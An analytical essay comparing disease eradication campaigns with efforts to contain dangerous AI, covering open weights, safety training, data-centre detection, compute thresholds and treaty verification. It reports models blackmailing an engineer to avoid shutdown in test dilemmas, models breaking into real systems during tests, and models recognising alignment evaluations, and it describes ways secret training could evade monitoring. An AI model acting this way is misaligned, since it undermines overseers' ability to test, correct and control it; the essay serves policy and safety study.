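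### Measles: the same advantages, but a faster virus

Measles appears to meet several of the conditions that made smallpox eradication possible. It has no animal reservoir, nearly everyone who catches it develops a rash, and survivors are immune for life. The vaccine is safe, cheap and does not spread from person to person.

The main difference is how contagious it is. Winter and Moss cite an R0 of 12 to 18, which means that 92–95% of people must be immune. In most poor countries, children get their first dose at nine months, and about 15% of them do not become immune, according to Davis and Mbabazi (2017), in *Challenges to global measles eradication*. Suppose that every child received this one dose. With an R0 of 15, each patient would still infect

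15 × 0.15 = 2.25

others. With smallpox and an R0 of 5, the same level of immunity would give 0.75, and outbreaks would die out. Measles programmes therefore have to reach nearly every child twice.

Containment cannot easily make up the difference. It would have to prevent 56% of the remaining transmission, but patients spread measles before the rash appears, and the virus can stay in the air of a waiting room after an infected child has left. Small groups of unvaccinated people can start large outbreaks. In 1999, five cases in a Dutch primary school led to 2,961 cases, although 96% of the country's children had reportedly been vaccinated.

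Measles has still disappeared from many countries for years at a time, and 83 had eliminated it by the end of 2022. The Americas eliminated it as a region in 2016 but lost that status in 2018, after the virus became endemic again in Venezuela and Brazil. The region regained the status in 2024 and lost it again in 2025 because of a long outbreak in Canada. CIDRAP's *Episode 211*, a podcast from the time of the 2026 World Cup, discussed how the United States was likely to lose its elimination status.

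The world has never tried to eradicate measles, so these setbacks do not prove that an attempt would fail. All six WHO regions have adopted elimination goals, but the World Health Assembly has set no eradication goal. Davis and Mbabazi think the Assembly is unlikely to set one until polio is gone or nearly gone, since years of missed polio deadlines have discouraged donors. Winter and Moss favour waiting until success is in sight and then making a short, intense effort. WHO did almost the opposite with smallpox, adopting the goal first and finding the money seven years later.

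### Which conditions were necessary?

| | Smallpox | Polio | Guinea worm | Rinderpest | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No animal reservoir** | Yes | Yes | No; dogs, cats and baboons | Yes, though wild animals caught it | Yes |
| **Visible cases** | Nearly all | Under 1% paralysed | Yes, a year after infection | Most; some strains were mild | Nearly all, but patients spread it before the rash |
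| **Lasting immunity** | Years, from one dose | Several doses; separate for each type | None | Lifelong, from one dose | Lifelong, but needs two doses for high coverage |
| **Containment** | Worked where many were immune | Needs mass vaccination over wide areas | The main method | Finished what mass vaccination began | Rarely enough |
| **Main backers** | Both superpowers, WHO, Sweden | WHO, UNICEF, CDC, Rotary | Carter Center, WHO, affected countries | FAO, African governments, European donors | Regional programmes only |
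| **Result** | Eradicated | Two of three wild types gone | 10 human cases in 2025 | Eradicated | Eliminated in 83 countries by 2022 |

The lack of a reservoir is the condition most likely to be necessary. Both successful campaigns, against smallpox and rinderpest, had this advantage, and the yellow fever campaign failed because monkeys carried the virus. But rinderpest shows that a virus can infect wild animals and still be eradicable, as long as it cannot persist in them. If the Guinea worm campaign succeeds, it will show that people can also eliminate a true reservoir when they own most of the infected animals and can tie them up.

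Eradication seems possible without easily visible cases, but at a high price. Two types of wild poliovirus disappeared even though they paralysed fewer than one in a hundred of the people they infected. Eliminating them took laboratories around the world and repeated vaccination of hundreds of millions of children, and the polio campaign has cost more than US$20 billion. International spending on the Intensified Programme against smallpox would be well under US$1 billion in today's money. The campaign to eradicate yaws, a bacterial skin disease, in the 1950s and 1960s lacked comparable laboratory tests and fared worse. Teams carried out mass treatment, but many people with hidden infections went untreated and later relapsed.

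The Guinea worm campaign suggests that immunity, too, can be replaced by another way of breaking the cycle of transmission. But the work of blocking transmission has to continue until the last worm is gone, because people who have had the disease can catch it again. The Rockefeller Foundation began a campaign against hookworm in 1907, but it failed. Treatment rarely cleared the worms completely, and people soon caught them again. The malaria campaign, which also could not count on lasting immunity, failed as well.

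Containment helped in every campaign that eradicated its disease or came close, but it is almost a different method for each disease. For Guinea worm, for example, it means keeping an infected person's leg out of ponds.

Superpower cooperation seems the easiest condition to replace. Rinderpest ended without a joint American and Soviet programme, and a private organisation has led the work on Guinea worm. But all these campaigns needed permission to work in every infected place, and local groups at war could refuse it. In 1995 Carter negotiated a ceasefire of nearly six months in Sudan's civil war so that health workers could reach infected villages. In Mali, fighting is still the main obstacle to ending Guinea worm.

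These judgements rest on very few cases, including only two successes. If half of all diseases had some irrelevant trait, both successes would share it a quarter of the time by chance. The sample is also biased, because officials chose later targets partly for their resemblance to smallpox. The failed campaigns each lacked at least one of the three biological conditions, but they also had weaker tools and less experienced staff, so it is hard to say which shortcoming mattered most. A conclusion that a condition is unnecessary would be firmer, because a single success without it would be proof. The outcome of the Guinea worm campaign therefore matters a great deal to this argument.

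### How close smallpox came to failing

Smallpox was biologically well suited to eradication, yet eradicating it still took 18 years from the first resolution. Some writers argue that the campaign only narrowly succeeded. They point to the two-vote margin in 1966, the doubts of WHO's Director-General and the improvised containment in eastern Nigeria, and conclude that with slightly different decisions smallpox could have kept circulating for decades, as polio has. The campaign's leaders also thought it was a close call, though people who succeed at something difficult may exaggerate how close they came to failing.

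The vote is weaker evidence than it looks. If Candau's budget had lost, the Assembly would still have had to pass some budget, and the American proposal included US$1.4 million for smallpox. Both superpowers had also already committed their own aid. The campaign would probably still have gone ahead, but more slowly and with less money.

A slower campaign might have overlapped with the HIV epidemic. American doctors published the first reports of what became known as AIDS in June 1981, less than four years after the last natural case of smallpox. If smallpox had survived into the late 1980s, vaccinators in parts of Africa would have been giving live vaccinia to many people with immune systems weakened by HIV, often without anyone knowing.

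Smallpox vaccination could endanger people with HIV. In 1984 the US military vaccinated a 19-year-old recruit who had an undiagnosed HIV infection, and vaccinia, the live virus in the vaccine, spread across his body. He recovered from the vaccinia infection after treatment with antibodies from vaccinated people, but later died of AIDS.

Whether this would have stopped the campaign depends on where smallpox survived and for how long. It lasted longest in South Asia and the Horn of Africa, where HIV was still rare in the early 1980s. A five-year delay would therefore probably have done little harm, unless smallpox had also returned to central or eastern Africa. A delay of ten or fifteen years would have been much more dangerous. Even then, teams could have limited vaccination to people near an outbreak, most of whom would have been in more danger from variola major than from the vaccine. West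 Germany had also licensed modified vaccinia Ankara, the safer strain, in 1977, though nobody had tested it against smallpox in an endemic country. Fear might have done more damage, since a few deaths after vaccination could have led families to hide patients again.

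## Whether AI has anything like a reservoir or lasting immunity

Smallpox had no animal reservoir, and one vaccination protected a person for years. Whether dangerous AI offers similar advantages depends on what counts as a case.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a huge set of numbers that determine how it responds. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights to improve its output. Further training teaches it to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the projects that build them.

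Most frontier developers keep the weights of their models private and let customers use the models over the internet. They can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it on their own computers.

### Three meanings of a case

A case of dangerous AI could be:

- **a project** that is training a dangerous model;
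- **a model** that already exists and could do serious harm;
- **an agent**, meaning a model that acts on computers by itself, which copies itself to other machines without permission.

Smallpox passed only from one patient to another. Of the three kinds of AI case, only self-copying agents would spread this way. A training project can start without any contact with an earlier one. A model can sit on a disk for years, like a forgotten vial of smallpox, and still work when someone loads it.

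Self-copying agents are also the most speculative of these dangers. The nearest incidents in 2026 happened during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside tester's set-up connected the models to the internet. In a separate British government test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, where it took unauthorised actions. All these models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic describes break-ins rather than copying, but an agent would probably have to break into other computers before copying itself to them.

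### Published methods and large data centres

For training projects, the obvious reservoir is knowledge. Researchers have published the basic methods, and many thousands of people can use them. Stopping every current project would leave that knowledge in place, and it is unclear whether anyone could eradicate it. Smallpox now has a weak reservoir of this kind, since scientists who can recreate horsepox could probably recreate variola.

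But nobody can train a model with knowledge alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. A home computer's graphics card doing 100 trillion calculations a second would take about 1,800 years to do the same. Projects on this scale need large data centres. People who know the methods but have no data centre are a little like the Serengeti's wildebeest, which could not sustain rinderpest without cattle.

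The computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability may be falling. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Some of the reduction may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. If so, each frontier model makes the next project easier, and stopping one project would also slow others.

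### Open weights as a reservoir

Published weights are the closest thing to an animal reservoir for models that already exist. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the risk from releasing a dangerous model's weights persistent and irreversible. People can store and share copies where no developer can reach them.

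The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. The table combines estimates from AISI, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and *how far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post that used 17 benchmarks (standard tests).

| What the researchers compared | How far open models lagged | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
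| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *how far behind are open models* |
| Open models that fit on a consumer graphics card, 2025 | Up to a year | Epoch AI |

Open models did worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, so public scores probably overstate their ability. It is unclear whether open models are catching up with closed ones. AISI found that their lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of their general lag grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four. AISI also did not know whether open models would match the large jump in hacking skill it saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. All these estimates count from a closed model's release, so they leave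 out any time the developer had the model before releasing it.

Using a given level of capability also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. These figures cover running a model but not training it, so the decline affects how many people could afford to use a dangerous model, not how many could afford to build one.

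At that average rate, a task that costs US$1 million to run today would cost about US$77,000 in a year and US$5,900 in two. In practice, costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. Nils Lehr, a reader of the Epoch AI article, objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so part of the fall may be due to subsidy.

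Low prices alone do not create a reservoir, because a company selling access to a cheap closed model can still refuse a customer. The danger is greater when people can run a capable model at home. *a year to fix security*, a personal blog post, cites a test in which a small version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran on a graphics card costing about US$6,000.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are becoming cheaper as well as better. This is a sound point about competition for ordinary customers, but it is much less reassuring about criminals, who might accept a worse model if nobody could monitor them or cut them off. The open models were also cheaper in AISI's tests. A long simulated attack on a company network cost about US$85 with Anthropic's Claude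 Opus 4.5 and US$46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which got equally far.

Unlike an animal reservoir, this one exists because companies choose to publish model weights. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company was giving access only to selected security partners. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model at hacking. The restriction seems to have lasted two months at most, but it shows that even a company that usually publishes its weights can delay doing so.

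The same reservoir would supply self-copying agents. Even if the authorities shut down every unauthorised copy, somebody could start another from a downloaded file.

### Whether safety training lasts

Safety training is like a vaccine if the model is treated as the patient. It has one advantage over smallpox vaccine, which is that every exact copy of a model keeps the protection, whereas babies are born susceptible even if their parents were vaccinated. The protection depends on whether the training works in unfamiliar situations, survives further training and withstands attempts to remove it.

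Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied the first two of these at Anthropic. The company had found that models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

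A quite different set of examples, in which a human user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked better still. The researchers needed only about a twenty-eighth as much of this material to match their best result from the lookalike dilemmas, and the model also did better in a broader audit. This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to situations unlike those in the training data.

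Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test scenarios, almost never chose blackmail in the tests. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A rotary lancet could leave a scar even when the smallpox vaccine was dead, and Sonnet 4.5's good score was similarly misleading. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on material close to the test makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

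Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effects lasted. They trained small models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, then put them through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The improvement survived and grew. But this later training was also meant to make the models harmless, so the experiment did not show whether the improvement would survive training that works against it. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

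*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used to develop them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers still had to apply the method to each larger model. A developer that trains a new model from scratch has to apply it again, just as each new person has to be vaccinated.

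Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team at Anthropic examines models' internal workings, partly to learn why they misbehave. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less reasoning for a human to check.

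Kutasov and colleagues show that broad protection is possible in older models and on chosen tests. For current models, Lindsey's judgement probably deserves more weight, because his team investigates how those models fail in use. The incidents of summer 2026 support his judgement. Anthropic had applied the new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, but it still attributed the break-ins partly to its models' willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task.

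Safety training is weakest against people who hold the weights. AISI reports that such people can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of open models. Monitoring and bans might catch what the training misses, but they are impossible once the weights are public. The smallpox campaign never faced this problem because nobody could undo a vaccination. Present safety training therefore gives open models nothing like lasting immunity.

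### Society as the immune party

One can also compare society, rather than the model, to the vaccinated person. In this comparison, dangerous models may still exist, but they do less harm because people have fixed the weaknesses the models could exploit.

The best evidence for this comes from software. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to more capable models and better techniques for directing them. In an earlier effort, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla fixed most of the problems in its next major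 release.

A repaired software flaw usually stays repaired, so software updates resemble the smallpox vaccine more than safety training does. But each repair fixes only one flaw, and programmers keep writing code with new ones. Repairing software also doesn't protect against other dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Updates have another weakness that vaccines do not. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can study a repair before users receive it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly US$1,000 each. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 Firefox repairs and found a median wait of 19 days before they reached users. That is quick compared with businesses, which often take many weeks or months to fix a known flaw. Mozilla has responded by issuing minor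 updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

The herd immunity formula used for smallpox could apply to self-copying agents. If each copy would otherwise spread to three more computers, protecting over two thirds of all computers would make the outbreak shrink. But this assumes the agent picks computers at random. An agent that searched for unprotected computers could keep spreading at much higher levels of protection, as smallpox did in poorly vaccinated hamlets when overall vaccination was high.

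Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's company has an interest in open models, but he is right that defenders can share a solution widely. Papadatos is more persuasive about hospitals and other slow organisations, which are the most likely to remain unprotected, like unvaccinated hamlets in the smallpox campaign.

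### A virus that stayed the same

Supporters of the comparison can make a better case by combining these points. Published weights do not become more capable by themselves, although people can find better ways to use them. If defences keep improving, a model that is dangerous in 2026 may be fairly harmless a few years later, even if copies remain on millions of disks. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a longer lag would give them more. The developers who add to the reservoir by publishing weights are also few enough to negotiate with, and working with dog owners has worked fairly well against the Guinea worm reservoir in dogs.

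Smallpox vaccine worked as well in 1977 as in 1967 because the virus stayed the same, but AI developers keep producing more capable models, and a defence against one may fail against the next. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise consider the alignment of superintelligent models unsolved. This is a serious objection to counting on either training or software repairs for immunity, because both need constant renewal, which is control rather than eradication under the 1997 definitions.

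A reservoir is less of a concern if the AI counterpart of a smallpox case is a training project. A project that never finishes leaves no weights for anyone to copy or alter, and restarting it takes a large data centre as well as knowledge. AI therefore comes closest to smallpox's lack of a reservoir before a dangerous model exists, and the similarity largely disappears once someone publishes the weights.

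## Whether dangerous AI development can be seen and contained

To stop a training project before it produces a dangerous model, somebody has to find it. Smallpox teams looked for a rash, and the comparable sign of a large AI project is its data centre, which uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that its owner can hardly hide it. Researchers measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW). The largest sites are approaching 1,000 MW or more, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares to the electricity use of about a million American homes.

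### What a large project shows

| Sign | How outsiders can observe it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Satellite images of cleared land, new roofs and finished halls | Underground sites, converted factories |
| Cooling | Fans, chillers or cooling towers on roofs and beside buildings | Designs with no visible fans, small sites |
| Power | Substations, backup generators, air-quality permits, utility records | Private generators, or neighbours that use as much power |
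| Chip purchases | Sales records of a few manufacturers | Resellers and smugglers |
| Spending | Company accounts and loans; computing equipment that draws 1,000 MW costs about US$38 billion, buildings included | Secret state budgets |
| Staff | Employment records, interviews, leaks | Small teams, strict secrecy |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers combine these signs. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana. They usually estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1,500 MW,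 far too much for a building of that size.

As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably small or outside the United States, where the researchers have concentrated their work. Some are hard to analyse. For example, Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside.

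Outsiders can also measure data centres in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. Its computing capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei and most of the other owners in the database were not hiding their sites, so the database is good evidence that outsiders can measure a declared data centre but much weaker evidence that they would find a secret one.

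Sales records cover more chips but give less information about each one. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip is not enough to know where it is or what it is used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its chips unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

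### When a project is small enough to hide

Satellite images work well for finding data centres down to about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by Joshua Clymer that searches these images. In its test, it recognised every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller sites. Sites above that size usually need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building, while a 1 MW site can use the same equipment as a hotel.

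The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to repeat two training runs. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and, more speculatively, 11 times as many for GPT-5. It assumes that the chips run at a third of their theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very large data centre | 1 day | 11 days |
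| 10,000 | 10 MW | Building with unusually large cooling plant | 10 days | 16 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hospital, hotel or supermarket | 15 weeks | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Shipping container with air conditioning | 3 years | 31 years |

A real project would take longer, because developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments before the final run. Even so, a site that looks like a hotel from above could probably repeat Kimi K2.5's training within a year. If models of that size turned out to be dangerous, inspectors could not rely on satellites to find the people training them.

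A determined government could hide a bigger site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one exotic possibility, a cluster of 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat in deep or rough water. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would have nearly 50 interruptions a day, and many repairs require somebody to unplug and clean cables by hand. Building the site would also involve large shipyards and cable-laying ships that can be tracked.

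Teague and colleagues think a secret site is more likely to be underground or inside an industrial building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a plan for enforcing it, suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since smelters and data centres use comparable amounts of power. An inspector inside the building would recognise a data centre immediately.

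### What outsiders cannot see

Better training methods don't require new buildings, so a developer can make a large advance without any change a satellite could detect. Outsiders usually learn of the advance when the developer releases a model or publishes its results.

Developers can also divide a training run among many sites, each of which could be too small to notice, although training slows when chips have to exchange data over long distances. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods needing less communication are making it easier to divide training this way, and that future projects might use consumer graphics cards, which most tracking proposals leave out.

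Distillation is also hard to spot, because a developer collecting a stronger model's output to train its own may look like an ordinary customer asking a lot of questions.

The most capable models may be ones that nobody outside the company can use. In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of its models, including an unreleased one that did better on that measure than any it was selling. Outsiders could compare it with the others only because OpenAI chose to publish the figure. Satellites do not help much, because AI companies rent space in other firms' data centres under secret contracts, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a building it has already measured.

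### Compute thresholds

Most proposed agreements would restrict training runs above a threshold of compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban runs above a fixed size, but the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations, a thousandfold difference. The draft treaty sets the lowest limit and would also require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips.

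A fixed threshold covers less and less as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that reaching a certain capability takes *C* calculations today and that efficiency improves *g*-fold a year. After *t* years the same capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ. This falls below a threshold *T* after

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*g*)

years. If a run is ten times over the threshold and *g* is 3, that takes 2.1 years. If *g* is 5 it takes 1.4 years, and if *g* is 10 it takes one.

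The common assumption that *g* = 3 comes from studies of models built before 2024, and it can fail badly, as GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 show. A threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would have covered GPT-5, which used about 6.4 × 10²⁵. At *g* = 3, it should have taken 1.7 years before an equally capable model could be trained below the threshold. Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index, was below it in less than six months. Taken literally, this pair implies a *g* of more than 100, which is surely not a general rate. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, and Kimi's developers may have benefited from distillation.

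*g* probably has no single value. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A small, hidden project would gain less from these improvements, so thresholds are somewhat more durable than the formula implies.

The newest evidence suggests that progress has sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how badly it predicts text it has not seen, using a measure called loss or, in another form, perplexity. Lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156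 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Those figures do not give a new value for *g*, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of research took effect at once. If so, the jump was partly a delayed catch-up, which might not continue. The data come from one company and a small sample of its own code, so they cannot settle the matter.

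A threshold also cannot easily cover progress made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Developers make these models largely through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The draft treaty therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ calculations for further training of an existing model.

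Regulators can keep lowering a size threshold, but eventually it will cover projects too small for anyone to detect. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much calculation per watt as the year before. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the power needed to reach a given capability in a given time falls 4.8-fold a year. About 1.6 years from now, a project that needs 130 MW today would need less than 10 MW. But the leading developers keep building larger sites, and the record for power capacity doubles every ten months. The leaders should therefore remain easy to see, even as projects that repeat their earlier work become easier to hide.

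### Limiting perplexity instead

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base safety limits on perplexity. Developers would adopt common limits, and each would promise not to cross the next one until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Such a limit would become outdated more slowly than a compute threshold, because better training methods lower perplexity just as extra compute does.

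Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning if it became a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites another concern from Anthropic's post, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

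OpenAI's models support the main objection to a limit based on loss, which is that capability can rise while loss barely changes. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's index, a gap slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but had only slightly better loss. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models. The same article adds that loss figures from different companies are hard to compare, because they depend on the data and on how each model divides text into pieces.

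Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much a limit on perplexity might slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect might be smaller, since developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Halving the speed would still help a good deal, but perplexity cannot be measured remotely, so someone would have to check it inside each company.

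### Finding the project but not the danger

Smallpox teams could usually identify the disease from a patient's rash, but an inspector in a data centre could not tell from the racks of chips what model they were training. Evaluators have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and one thing they test is alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

Models can often notice that a test environment looks fake or that a task is bait, which is a serious problem for alignment evaluations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

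Suppose a hypothetical model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluators' cases and never in real use, the evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.4% of cases instead of 10%. AISI's finding therefore makes a good test result weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that never noticed it was being tested. The finding does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved like the model in this example. A model can consider that it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, and if it has the same thought during ordinary work, it can't use that thought to tell tests from real use.

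Models in use may also become harder to monitor. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A dangerous model that passes its tests is more like a silent polio infection than a case of smallpox. Polio campaigns could detect silent infections by testing stool and sewage, and taking a sample does not change the virus. Testing a model's behaviour, however, may change that behaviour. The closest counterpart to a stool test would be a way to recognise danger from a model's internal workings, which Lindsey's team at Anthropic and others are still trying to develop.

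### Inspectors, chip tracking and informers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcing an agreement into three tasks: checking known sites, keeping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding chips already hidden. Of the eight proposals they reviewed, seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a register of chip locations, and five include protection for whistleblowers. They expect the first two tasks, but not the third, to remain feasible as thresholds fall.

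Chip tracking has the best prospects because so few companies can make the hardware. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. The smallpox campaign had no such chokepoint, since anyone with the disease could pass it on. But tracking would come too late for some of the millions of chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten also did not examine whether companies or governments would accept it.

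At registered sites, inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing without learning the owner's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, on the chips, on the equipment around them and through staff. Inspectors could monitor network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result matched. Some of these methods still need development. Until then, inspectors could switch off any site they could not check, which would be effective but would make an agreement much harder to accept. Six of the eight proposals would also let inspectors choose which sites to inspect, as the smallpox certification commissions did.

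Rewards for informers worked well in Somalia, where the public reported many of the outbreaks. A secret AI project might seem just as vulnerable. If each of 500 workers had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

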